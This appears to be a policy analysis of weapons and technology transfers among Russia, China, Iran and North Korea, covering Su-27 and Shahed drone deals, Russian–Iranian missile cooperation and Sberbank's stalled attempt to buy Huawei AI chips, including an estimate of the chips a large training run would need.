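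International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia* reports that the document came from a cybercrime group called Ares Leaks and that six Western intelligence agencies judged it authentic. Those agencies would welcome a quarrel between Russia and China, and outsiders can't repeat their checks. But separate evidence that Russian organisations have been hacked makes the FSB's concern quite believable.

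Russia and China agreed in 2009 and again in 2015 not to attack each other's computer networks. Hamilton and Stent nevertheless name seven Chinese groups that have broken into Russian government, defence, aerospace, energy or technology organisations. The hackers looked for information on nuclear submarines, drones, satellite communications and electronic warfare, and their attacks spiked just after the invasion of Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *China Allegedly Copied Dozens of Russian Weapons Systems Through Espionage and Cyberattacks* cites at least 21 Chinese spying and hacking cases against the Russian defence sector in 20 years. The true number is presumably higher, since successful spying is hard to detect.

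Russian courts have meanwhile been jailing scientists. Team 29, a Russian lawyers' group, counted 17 cases over two decades of people accused of passing secrets to China, compared with 18 involving the United States. Prosecutors charged Valery Mitko, who headed an Arctic research academy in St Petersburg, with giving China submarine technology. In 2024 courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, specialists in hypersonic flight at the same Novosibirsk institute, to 14 and 15 years for treason. Both cases reportedly involved China.

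These trials are weaker evidence of Chinese spying than the hacking is, because Russia tries treason cases in secret and its security services have a strong incentive to find traitors. CSIS also suggests that the number of cases grew partly because the Kremlin had encouraged contact with Chinese specialists, which gave investigators more meetings to treat as suspicious. But the trials probably discourage cooperation whether or not the charges are true, because Russian scientists invited to a Chinese laboratory have to consider that the government may approve of the trip and later prosecute them for it.

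### What distrust did to the deals

Distrust had different effects on different deals.

| Deal or request | What China could do afterwards | Effect of Russian distrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Su-27 licence, 1996 | Make it, except the engine | Russia kept back key systems and may have cancelled the rest |
| Su-33, 2006 | Nothing new from Russia | Russia refused |
| Su-35, 2015 | Use and partly maintain it | Long delay, demand for a larger order |
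| S-400, 2014 | Use and partly maintain it | Russia had earlier withheld its best systems |
| Missile warning, 2019 | Unclear | Possibly limited what Russia shared |
| Propellant, signed 2017 | Make it | FSB vetting, no known delay |
| Airborne equipment, 2024 | Use, maintain and perhaps make it, if delivered | Security checks on visitors |

Distrust stopped a few transfers, such as that of the RD-180 rocket engine, and delayed the Su-35. The most recent projects were also late, but for more ordinary reasons. The Chinese customer for the propellant hadn't paid, and the pandemic, bureaucracy and a Russian subcontractor's money problems delayed the "Sword" software. A delay alone is therefore not enough to show distrust.

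There is little sign that Russia charged extra for the risk of copying. It wanted to sell 48 Su-35s and settled for 24. China paid $2.5 billion, or about $104 million per aircraft, but the available figures do not separate the fighters from any equipment or services sold with them, so they cannot show whether the price included a surcharge. China did sign new intellectual property agreements, which CSIS considers a modest concession. Russia needed the customer too much to insist on more, even though the commitment problem gives a seller worried about copying reason to demand it.

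Since the invasion, Russia has relied more on supervision. When Chinese officers came to inspect a transport aircraft in Ryazan in March 2023, they had to leave their phones and cameras at the entrance and hand over their notes to be checked. The FSB let the visit go ahead, and two years later it let Chinese specialists into the powder factory in Perm. It has been clearing Chinese visitors to enter Russian arms plants even though it calls China an enemy in its internal papers, and it tells its officers not to mention the Chinese threat in public.

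That supports the argument in *China and Russia*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report, that cooperation overrides distrust. The service believes each government thinks the other might make a deal with the United States behind its back. They have responded with frequent closed consultations, largely at China's initiative, because each expects to gain more from the partnership than from Washington. The service also reports that joint research has intensified in satellite communications, stealth technology, AI and robotics. Soong, in *China–Russia military cooperation targeting Taiwan could link the European and Asia–Pacific theaters*, likewise sees the airborne deal as a step towards an alliance, though not one like NATO.

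The Estonian view is convincing on whether Russia and China cooperate, but less helpful on how deeply, because the chapter gives no examples of what their joint research has produced. Distrust can limit what a deal includes without reducing the number of deals, as it did when Russia kept the Su-27's engine out of the licence.

China's behavior as the giver matters most for AI, and self-interest seems to shape it more than distrust of Russia does. Hamilton and Stent find that Chinese companies sell Russia finished goods but avoid joint production and technology transfer in strategic industries. Beijing has not brought Russian firms into its semiconductor supply chains, and it bans the export of its technology for refining rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, even to partners. Russia shared the Su-27 because its arms factories were desperate for money. Chinese chipmakers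 are not desperate for sales, since they can't make enough AI chips for their customers at home.

*A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026) finds deeper ties than this. Russian arms exports to China have fallen, but the two-way exchange of industrial and scientific knowledge has grown, and some Russian defence production is moving to China. Maggard considers the relationship lopsided and thinks this may be to Moscow's disadvantage. Production in China would be the safest form of sharing for Beijing, because Russia would get the products while the machines and many of the skilled workers stayed in China. A Russian company could have chips made there, but only while Beijing allowed it.

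## Russia's wartime exchanges with Iran and North Korea

Until 2022 Russia was the supplier in its arms trade with Iran. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026) explains that Russia then wanted large numbers of attack drones for its war in Ukraine but lacked the expertise to make them, while years of sanctions had left Iran short of money. Iran sold Russia finished drones, and soon afterwards a factory to make them. Russia now builds hundreds a day and designs its own versions. This is the clearest recent case of one autocracy giving another the ability to make and then redesign a weapon.

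The weapon is the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven, delta-wing drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia calls it the Geran-2.

### A factory for $1.75 billion

The Washington Post reported in November 2022 that Iran would help Russia build drones, and in August 2023 it described a plan for 6,000 of them (both cited in CSIS, 2026). The price became public in February 2024, after the hacker group Prana Network broke into the server of Sahara Thunder, the Iranian company behind the sale.

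Iran asked for $375,000 for each drone assembled in Russia but settled for $193,000 each on an order of 6,000, according to Defense One (2024). Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported* adds that the price would have been $290,000 each on an order of 2,000. The underlying files call the drones boats, and Defense One was not certain that the "Dolphin" boat meant the Shahed-136. But other files discuss the drone's technical characteristics openly, and a slideshow on "motor boat production technology" contains several pictures of the aircraft.

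At $193,000 each, the 6,000 drones accounted for about $1.16 billion of the $1.75 billion contract. The other nearly $600 million covered setting up the factory, software, shipping, supervision and other services. WikIran, which also analysed the files, found a schedule of 100 drones a month for three months and 211 a month for the next 27.

Russia paid partly in gold. Firstpost quotes a Ukrainian official who put the amount at a little over two tonnes, which would be worth roughly $130 million at 2023 prices, less than a tenth of the contract. C4ADS (2025) found that the Russian buyer also wired money through the United Arab Emirates. The Russian news site 7x7 (2023) reported that Iran first wanted gold instead of roubles and later demanded dollars.

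Iran charged Russia a lot for its help. Russia agreed to pay about four times the $48,800 it expected each drone to cost once it made nearly everything itself. Charging early is one way to deal with the commitment problem, since Iran could not count on Russian gratitude after the factory was running.

### From kits to Russian designs

Iran delivered finished drones to Russia in 2022 and hundreds of disassembled ones in early 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*. The assembly site was the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* recounts that Russia founded the zone in 2006 to attract Western companies, which began pulling out after the invasion.

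Iran then supplied some or all of the machinery, production lines and assembly lines that Alabuga needed, according to *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025), a study funded by an initiative of the US European Command. C4ADS found that visits in both directions helped Russia make more of the drone at home, and that the visitors also discussed other kinds of weapons. *Russian Company Drake LLC's Procurements for JSC Alabuga's Military Drone Projects* (Albright and Faragasso, 2024) calls the agreement a "supply and franchise contract", which is a good description because Iran sold the drone together with the equipment and instructions for making it.

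The warhead was the hardest part to make in Russia. Its workshop had to be in a pit with no other buildings within several kilometres, so Alabuga planned to get warheads from Iran. In mid-2023, 7x7's sources expected Russia to need Iranian components for another two to three years.

That estimate was about right. By August 2025, analysts and intelligence officials believed that about 90% of the production stages took place in Russia, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The plant was making over 5,500 drones a month, and the cost per drone had fallen from $200,000 to $70,000, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise*. At that rate, Alabuga could make the contract's 6,000 drones in about five weeks instead of the scheduled two and a half years. Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to build 79,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025* reported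 that Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's plan for the year higher still, at 79,000 Shahed-type drones.

Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* points out that much of the "made in Russia" production is really the assembly of Chinese parts. Russia has largely replaced its dependence on Iran with dependence on China.

Russian engineers also changed the drone. The original carried a 40 to 50 kilogram warhead, and leaked Alabuga slides analysed by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) show that the company wanted deadlier warheads than those in the Iranian order. Lamson and Notte list further changes, including better resistance to jamming, less reliance on satellite navigation, some use of AI, and turbojet engines. The jet-powered Geran-3 is based on another Iranian design, the Shahed-238, and Russia may still have needed Iranian help with it. By 2026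 Russia was also making 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s a month, according to bne IntelliNews (*Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*).

### Why this transfer went so deep

The Shahed is a much simpler machine than the Su-27. Its body is carbon fibre and fibreglass, and its piston engine is a copy of a German one that Chinese factories also make. Withholding a part preserves leverage only if nobody else sells an equivalent, as when Russia withheld the Su-27's engine and China could not buy an equally good one elsewhere. Withholding the Shahed's engine would not have given Iran the same leverage, because Russia could order the Chinese version.

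Iran also risked little by selling Shahed drones to Russia. The United States had already imposed most of the sanctions it could, and Russia was unlikely to use the drones against Iran. In return, Iran received a payment that was large for a country in its position.

Russia was also well placed to learn because it had aircraft engineers, an empty industrial zone and a war in which it could test each change within weeks. A poorer buyer, or one at peace, might not have moved beyond assembling kits.

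Russia received finished drones from Iran first, then kits, and then moved to full production, which fits the theory. The speed of the transfer is more surprising, but Iran was under heavy pressure.

### Iran loses control of its drone

A Western intelligence source told CNN that the changes at Alabuga marked a "gradual loss of control for Iran over the final product", according to The Jerusalem Post. Other officials said Iran felt abandoned because it had helped Russia in the war and got little back. These accounts of Iran's feelings come from its adversaries, so the size of the rift is uncertain. Iran's loss of control is clear, however, because the production figures and the Russian redesigns both support it.

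Lamson and Notte reach a similar conclusion from Russian- and Persian-language sources. They compared what each country's armed forces needed from the other and found that Russia's reliance on Iran had peaked in late 2022 and 2023. Russia had since learned to make the drone, found other suppliers and started using different designs. North Korea had also become a more important source of weapons. Over the same period, Israeli attacks had damaged Iran's air defences and missile factories, so Iran needed more from Russia than before. They still expected the partnership to continue, with Iran as the dependent side.

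Some of the Russian contempt for Iran was public. After the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, in which Israel and then the United States bombed Iran, the analyst Ruslan Pukhov said Iran was in many ways a "paper tiger". He said Russia had to change the Shahed drone extensively to make it an effective weapon.

Besides the money, Iran gained from the deal by learning how its drones performed against Western air defences and jammers in Ukraine, which it could not have learned on a test range at home.

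### What Iran waited for

Iran already knew that Russian deliveries could depend on Russia's relations with other countries. Iran agreed to buy the S-300, a long-range air defence system, in 2007, but Russia suspended the sale in 2010, when it was seeking better relations with the United States and the UN had tightened sanctions on Iran. Russia lifted the ban in 2015, and Iran received the systems in 2016. Moscow had similarly withheld the model bomb from China in 1959, during its test-ban talks with the West. An Israeli military observer told Novaya Gazeta Europe that Israeli saboteurs and aircraft destroyed all four of Iran's S-300 units in June 2025.

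The Su-35 fighter has taken even longer. Militär Aktuell, an Austrian defence magazine, cites rumours from 2022 that Russia would supply fighters as compensation for the Shahed drones. If that was the deal, Iran delivered its drones first.

| Origin of the figure | Number of Su-35s | Expected delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence sources cited by i24NEWS, late 2022 | 24, built for Egypt | Not stated |
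| An Iranian member of parliament, January 2023 | Not stated | March 2023 |
| Hacker group Black Mirror, October 2025 | 48 | 2026 to 2028 |
| UNITED24 Media, late 2025 | 16 in production | 2025 to 2027 |
| Flug Revue, July 2026 | About 20 built, about 30 by early 2027 | After delays |

The files that Black Mirror took from Rostec list the 48 aircraft at about €6 billion, according to Iran International's *Leaked Russian files show Iran’s €6bn plan* (2025). Iran International is an opposition broadcaster, and its account relies on other outlets' reading of the files. The figure of 16 comes from letters between Russian aircraft factories, published in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Building Su-35 Fighter Jets for Iran*. The Ukrainian state backs UNITED24 Media and has an interest in showing that Russia arms Iran. However, the documents are quite specific. They include orders for sensors and ejection-seat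 parts, and three dates in 2024 on which the buyer completed advance payments. The buyer appears under the code K10, which one of the letters identifies as Iran.

Both numbers could be correct, because UNITED24 Media counted only the aircraft then in production, and 16 could be the first of three batches in an order for 48.

Besides price and quantity, the two sides had to settle how much technology Russia would transfer. In 2023 Iran's air force commander reportedly said that Russia was reluctant to share the technology for making spare parts or the knowledge needed to maintain the Su-35 jets in Iran, according to an analysis by Robert Czulda for the Stimson Center. Iran, by contrast, had just given Russia the production lines for the Shahed drone. The difference is partly technical, because a Su-35 is much harder to build and service than a Shahed, but withholding the knowledge would also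 keep Iran dependent.

Later leaks include unverified plans to assemble Su-35s in Iran from kits, but no evidence of an assembly line has appeared. Iran International cites a figure of 48 to 72 aircraft over several years. Militär Aktuell found the same numbers given as a yearly capacity and called them an almost absurd exaggeration.

Iran still had no confirmed Su-35s in November 2026. Flug Revue, a German magazine, had reported the handover of two in November 2024, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies found no satellite images or other visual evidence of them in Iran. Russia's reluctance may explain the missed delivery dates of 2023 to 2025, but it is a poor explanation for those of 2026. The Insider's *Iran says Russian Su-35 fighter jets will arrive only after war* (2026) cites Iranian air force sources who said that Russia was ready to deliver 20 jets in July 2026, but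 that Iran asked to wait because it feared American strikes would destroy them before it could move them underground. An Iranian army spokesman has since said that the jets will come after the war.

### Russia and China in the wars on Iran

Russia did very little for Iran during the Twelve-Day War in June 2025. Lamson and Notte found no evidence that it provided anything for defence or retaliation, even though it could have shared satellite images or advice without sending weapons. Putin said Russia had earlier offered Iran a complete air defence system and Iran had declined. Russian officials also pointed out that the partnership treaty didn't oblige them to help.

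By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Russia had supplied it with Yak-130 training jets, up to six Mi-28 attack helicopters, dozens of Spartak armoured vehicles, and sniper rifles (Smagin 2026, *How Far Can Russian Arms Help Iran?*). None of these could stop an air campaign, although the Spartaks had helped suppress protests in January. Iran had also ordered 500 shoulder-fired Verba launchers and about 2,500 missiles for €500 million, but Verbas cannot reach high-flying bombers, and most were not due until 2027 to 2029. Smagin thinks Russia agreed to sell them because it had little use for them in Ukraine.

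Russia helped Iran more once this war began. According to the Middle East Institute (2026), Russia gave Iran satellite images of bases that Iran later attacked, including Diego Garcia and Al Udeid in Qatar, and a list of 55 energy targets in Israel. Both claims come largely from Ukrainian and Israeli reporting, but the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran. Russia also sent parts for drones that pilots steer through an optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. The institute also says that Russia kept delivering fighter jets during the war, but if it means the Su-35, the evidence does not support this.

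*Russia Is Meddling for Meddling's Sake in the Middle East* (Smagin, 2026) reports that in March Russia started sending Iran Geran drones, an improved version of Iran's own design. Seven months earlier, analysts had told CNN that Russia might export the drone, "maybe even to Tehran itself".

It is hard to tell which drones in the war were Russian. On 1 March a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. *Russia Is Fighting This War On Iran's Side, And Trump Knows It* (Shalev, 2026) quotes a Washington Post article reporting that US Army investigators found the drone was jet-powered, like Russian versions in Ukraine. But Iran designed the jet-powered Shahed-238 before Russia copied it, so the engine does not show where the drone came from.

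Smagin judged in April that Russia's help was limited and that Moscow mainly wanted something to bargain with. According to Politico, Russia had offered to stop sharing intelligence with Iran if the United States stopped sharing it with Ukraine. That offer was unlikely to reassure Iran's leaders. Russia also had a military reason to help, because interceptors fired at Iranian drones could not go to Ukraine.

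The war in Ukraine has continued to limit what Russia can send, according to a November Le Monde report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Insider's *Russia agreed to supply Iran with at least 90 missile launchers* (2026) describes a leaked production plan for helicopter-mounted launchers. The private Ukrainian group Dallas Analytics said it had obtained the plan. Photographs confirm that the helicopters reached Iran, but nobody has shown that the launchers did.

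Russia can spare know-how more easily than weapons, and its technical cooperation with Iran has deepened. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Russia was secretly helping Iran develop supersonic cruise missiles. On 2 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that specialists from the Russian rocket-engine company Energomash were helping Iran master the RD-250, a Soviet-designed engine suitable for intercontinental missiles. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia is helping Iran build ICBMs that could reach Europe* (2026) summarises both reports.

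Iran received information about the RD-250 engine from North Korea in 2011 but did not test the engine until March 2025. Sanctions and other priorities may explain some of the 14-year delay, but the delay is also what one would expect if a design is worth much less without experienced teachers. Energomash now provides the teachers, and other Russian companies have supplied materials and components.

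Russia seems to be withholding the most dangerous missile technology. An intercontinental missile has to correct its course in space and protect its warhead on the way down, and the Journal found no evidence of Russian help with either. In a joint project to design a new space rocket, Iran is developing the side boosters while Russia works on the more complex parts. American officials think Russia is transferring critical technology slowly, according to HuffPost Greece. Nicole Grajewski, who studies the relationship at Sciences Po in Paris, said that helping Iran produce technology relevant to such missiles would nevertheless be "a qualitatively different level of cooperation".

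These reports weaken the conclusion of *Russia and Iran* (2026), an article in *Middle East Policy*, that the war exposed the limits of the partnership. The war did show limits to Russia's military support, since Russia has sent no troops and few major weapons. But teaching Iranians to make rocket engines is closer cooperation than anything Russia is known to have offered Iran in earlier wars.

Much less is public about China. Before the war Iran had bought Chinese air defence systems, but the bombing quickly neutralised them along with the Russian ones. An Iranian lawmaker said in October 2025 that China's long-range HQ-9 system was arriving in substantial numbers. A sale of Chinese J-10C fighters was reported that summer, but no delivery has been confirmed. *Wartime Support to Iran* (Alhasan, Grajewski and Tavares, 2026), the announcement of a panel discussion in Washington, credits both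 China and Russia with transferring drone and missile technology but does not name a Chinese item. China may have been more careful than Russia, or better at hiding what it sent.

### North Korea's shells and soldiers

By volume, North Korea has given Russia more than Iran has. From autumn 2023 it sent artillery shells, short-range ballistic missiles, anti-tank missiles and long-range guns. A year later, Ukraine's General Staff estimated that more than half of the shells Russia fired were North Korean. North Korea then sent troops to fight in Russia's Kursk region, and in May 2025 Putin publicly embraced their generals at the Victory Day parade in Moscow.

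Russia's transfers to North Korea are harder to document. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven countries set up after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts, reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied air defence equipment and electronic jammers. It also reported that Russia had shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine. Lamson and Notte note that Ukraine found the missiles had become markedly more accurate, which is consistent with Russia sharing that data. The head of Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia would help North Korea make Shahed-type drones, which would spread an Iranian design to a third country. Claims about Russian help with satellites and submarines rest on weaker evidence.

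The data on missile performance may have been the most valuable item North Korea received. Russia was firing the missiles anyway, so producing the data took no extra effort, and North Korea could not have obtained it at home.

North Korea has also kept more leverage than Iran. Russia uses up North Korean shells and has to ask for more, whereas it needed Iran less with each month that Alabuga operated. Lamson and Notte's colleagues observed construction at two North Korean arms factories, which suggests that the country expects the orders to continue. North Korea will lose much of this leverage when the war in Ukraine ends, so it has good reason to collect payment now.

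### Would AI fit into such a trade?

War deepened these transfers, as the theory predicts, but a partner's need was not enough. The giver also has to want something, such as money, fighter jets, or trouble for a common enemy. Iran badly needed Russian help in June 2025 and got almost none. That war lasted only 12 days, and the United States had been seeking better relations with Russia that spring. In 2026 the fighting went on for months, and Russia could gain by tying down American forces and weapons.

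AI chips resemble North Korea's shells, because the buyer has to come back for more. Unpublished model weights are closer to the Shahed's production lines, which Russia could run without Iran. But Russia would find it harder to carry on alone with a model than with a drone. When it stopped buying from Iran, it could buy the drone's engines and flight controllers from China. If China cut Russia off from AI, Russia would have no comparable supplier to turn to.

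China also faces none of the pressure that Iran faced in 2022, so Russian gold would probably not tempt it. In a war over Taiwan, China might want drones from a plant that makes thousands a month, but its own armed forces would then get priority for every chip. China would find it easier to offer access to a model or send a few engineers than to supply hardware, much as Russia has found it easier to send Iran rocket specialists than jets.

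Iran and North Korea have less to offer Beijing, and they could not get AI chips from Russia instead, although Russia and Iran signed a memorandum in March 2025 on jointly producing microelectronics. The AI that Russia could share with Iran is the kind already in its own drones. Lamson and Notte list Russian help in using AI for Iranian missile and drone strikes as a plausible next step. That would require combat data and small computers, both of which Russia can get.

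## AI chips: Russia's attempts to buy from China

Russia can get small computers for its drones, but it is very short of the large chips used to train AI models. Sberbank's attempt to buy some from China is the clearest public case of one authoritarian state asking another for what it needs to build advanced AI.

### What Sberbank asked for

Gref spoke about using Chinese chips on 20 May 2026, while Putin was visiting Beijing. The political timing was favourable, since Putin and Xi issued a joint declaration that day calling for closer cooperation in AI, including in defence and open-source software. But Gref did not say which chips he wanted, Reuters reported.

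Gref probably wanted Huawei's Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* explains that the 950PR is better at running finished models and the 950DT at training new ones, so Sberbank would need both. But in May the 950DT was not due to ship until the last quarter of the year, so Gref could not have obtained it then, even from a willing seller.

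On 5 June he said Russia was six to eight months behind China in AI, mainly because it lacked computing capacity (RIA Novosti quoted him in full). On 23 September he put the gap at about six months and said he feared it would last, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. He explained that the developers who can run the most experiments in parallel are now winning. A lab with more chips can test more designs and training methods at once, so it finds the good ones sooner.

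These figures are rough estimates from Gref, who has a reason to blame hardware. He wants more chips, and he said that Russia's AI team was as good as America's. The figures therefore don't show that Russia was catching up over the summer. Kommersant also summarised him as saying that Chinese companies face no limits on computing capacity, which is wrong.

Reuters reported in late November that the talks had been inconclusive, and no deal had become public by then. Sberbank still released a new version of GigaChat, so the shortage had slowed its work but not stopped it. At the same event, according to AsiaOne, Putin also named electricity and power grids as bottlenecks, so a shipment of chips would not have removed every bottleneck.

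Sberbank is also developing its own chip. On 30 November Kommersant reported that the bank had built a prototype optoelectronic processor, which combines light and electronics and performs just over a trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950PR is rated at roughly a thousand times that speed.

### China's own shortage

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people who work with Huawei's AI chips described them as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One called them "less than H100", referring to a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them together, and it showed a system of 8,192 at the conference. Graylin and colleagues think this approach is expensive but workable for training models, and less effective for making them cheap to run. A foreign buyer would therefore want Huawei's networking equipment as well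 as its chips.

Huawei can't make enough of even these chips. It planned to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, with full shipments starting in the second half, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, has to discard many because of defects. Turning a wafer into a finished processor takes about eight months, according to Tom's Hardware. If SMIC had started a batch for Sberbank on the day Gref spoke, the chips would not have been ready until January 2027. We can therefore infer very little from the lack of any delivery by November, and only somewhat more from the lack of a contract.

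Chinese companies had already ordered most of what Huawei could make. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode (2025). The 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan early in 2026 and over 80,000 by September. At those prices, ByteDance could buy between 500,000 and 670,000 of them, or at least two-thirds of the year's target, if it spent the whole budget on them. Alibaba and Tencent were also placing bulk orders. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

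Sberbank could not easily have bought older chips either, because the previous model, the Ascend 910C, had reportedly sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

The best evidence of scarcity comes from Huawei itself. In October Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Ascend production fell far short of demand in China and that Huawei had no plans for now to expand fully into foreign markets. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly "Huawei's AI chips: not enough to sell", 2026) adds that only modest numbers of the 950PR had reached the market and that Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand. Huawei's phones need the same factories. Huawei might have exaggerated the shortage to justify higher prices, but it probably did not invent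 it, because customers were paying those prices.

### How many chips a training run would take

Whether this shortage rules out helping Russia depends on how many chips Russia would need. Suppose Sberbank wanted to train a model in 90 days using 10^26 operations. That would be a large training run, though the biggest American ones use more.

The first step is to find the chip's speed. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives a peak of 2 exaFLOPS (2 × 10^18 operations per second) and describes a demonstration system of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips. If the peak figure is for that system, each chip reaches about 2 petaFLOPS. That speed is for four-bit numbers, which are very coarse for training. At eight bits, it halves to about 1 petaFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second.

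No chip reaches its peak speed for long, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 30% utilisation, which is a reasonable assumption for a large cluster, the sum is:

Chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.3 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 43,000

That is nearly 6% of Huawei's 2026 target for the 950PR. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chips needed | Share of 750,000 |
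| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 43,000 | 5.7% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 21,000 | 2.9% |
| 20% utilisation | 64,000 | 8.6% |
| 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 86,000 | 11.4% |
| A model with a tenth of the training compute | 4,300 | 0.6% |

I suspect 43,000 is too low. The 950PR is not the version meant for training, and a team new to the hardware would probably use less of its speed than ByteDance would. The calculation also leaves out the experiments that Gref considers so important. If they took as much computing as the final run, Sberbank would need twice as many chips or twice as long. If Huawei misses its target, as Xu's remarks suggest it might, the same number of chips would be a larger share of its output.

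China could spare 6%, but the loss would hurt. That is about a quarter of the chips DeepSeek wants for one data centre. Beijing could order Huawei to supply them if it thought a Russian frontier model was worth the trouble, but ByteDance and Alibaba would complain. Because chips are scarce, Huawei is unlikely to turn away its best customers for Russia on its own initiative, so a large sale would be a political decision.

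A few thousand chips would let Sberbank run its existing models for more customers or train a much smaller one, and selling them would barely reduce Huawei's supply. The shortage is therefore a very good explanation for why Sberbank has not received 43,000 chips, but a weaker one for why it has apparently not received 2,000.

China could also let Sberbank train the model in China. Huawei could rent the chips to someone else after 90 days, whereas a buyer would keep them for years.

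### Price and software

Price probably did not stop the deal. At 80,000 yuan each, 43,000 chips would cost about 3.4 billion yuan, or about 44 billion roubles ($520 million) at September's exchange rates. Servers, networking and buildings would add a lot to that. But Sberbank expected to make about 500 billion roubles from AI in 2026, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2026). The bank's own figure may well be generous, but a buyer with anything like that income could afford the chips.

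The purchase would still be enormous by Russian standards. All the AI accelerators sold in Russia in 2025 cost 62.7 billion roubles, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*, and the best-selling model was Nvidia's RTX 4060, a gaming card. Allen Maggard of C4ADS told the site that Russia's defence industry could afford Western chips for individual weapons, at least for now, but that its civilian technology companies could not. He sees China as the cheapest option left for those companies, so price is as much a reason for Sberbank to buy from Huawei as a reason not to.

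Software is an obstacle because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and CUDA code doesn't run on a Huawei chip without changes. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, raised this problem two weeks after Gref's trip to China. He told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, that any alternative chip would struggle to set a new standard. Huawei appears to have a long way to go. By its own count, 5,270 developers use its AI chip software in a given month, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported.

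But Chinese companies have the same problem with CUDA, and they are queuing for the chips. The 950PR appealed to them partly because its software imitates Nvidia's more closely, so programmers can keep most of their habits (Wccftech describes the method). On 30 September DeepSeek also published tools that let the same Python code run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and anyone can download them, including Sberbank. Software problems might lead Sberbank to order fewer chips or take longer to use them, but they do not explain why the bank has no deal at all.

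### Sanctions and Beijing's wishes

According to Graylin and colleagues, other companies at the Shanghai conference wanted Washington to take them off its blacklists, but Huawei had accepted that its listing was permanent. Huawei therefore had less reason than the other companies to avoid Russian customers. It is also becoming less dependent on foreign memory, which had given Washington another way to put pressure on it. The Ascend 950 is its first AI chip to use memory Huawei designed, although the company has said little about who makes the memory or in what quantities.

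Huawei is already on a US trade blacklist, but the United States could still add financial sanctions, which would make banks and customers in third countries afraid to deal with it. If Huawei succeeds in selling AI chips abroad, it will have more foreign customers to lose, so its fear of sanctions could grow just as the chip shortage eases.

Beijing may have held back to avoid antagonising Washington. Xi was expected to meet Trump on 24 September, and the request Graylin heard most often at the conference was to take Chinese firms off the blacklists. Selling tens of thousands of AI chips to a sanctioned Russian bank would probably have made that request harder to win. There is no direct evidence that anyone in Beijing considered this in Sberbank's case, but it would be surprising if nobody had.

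In December 2022 Kommersant reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had stopped exports of processors from the Chinese company Loongson to Russia. If the report was right, China was then unwilling to sell Russia even general-purpose processors, which are much less sensitive than AI chips.

That may have changed. Tramplin Electronics, a young Russian company, now markets a processor called Irtysh based on a Loongson design. Irtysh could be anything from a relabelled Chinese chip to one that Russian engineers have adapted, so it is hard to say how much technology was transferred. Element, the Russian chipmaker in which Sberbank bought a 41.9% stake in January, has reportedly started making chips in China for the Chinese car market. This is hard to reconcile with Hamilton and Stent's finding that Beijing keeps Russian firms out of its semiconductor supply chains, although car chips are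 far less advanced than the Ascend 950. Beijing seems to have become more relaxed about ordinary chips, while considering tighter controls on exports of more advanced semiconductor technology, according to press reports in July.

### Where Huawei is offering its chips

Huawei has been looking for foreign customers for its AI chips despite the shortage at home, so a general refusal to sell abroad would not explain Russia's failure to get any. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets. The head of its cloud business in Latin America said that it was considering using Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It was also reportedly preparing to launch them in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). Most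 of these are plans, and Huawei has not said how many chips they would involve. The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (2026), citing Reuters, says that the shortage has forced Huawei to limit its foreign supplies.

Beijing backs the campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, so it has no general objection to exporting Ascend chips. If it objects to selling them to Russia, the reason would have to be specific to Russia.

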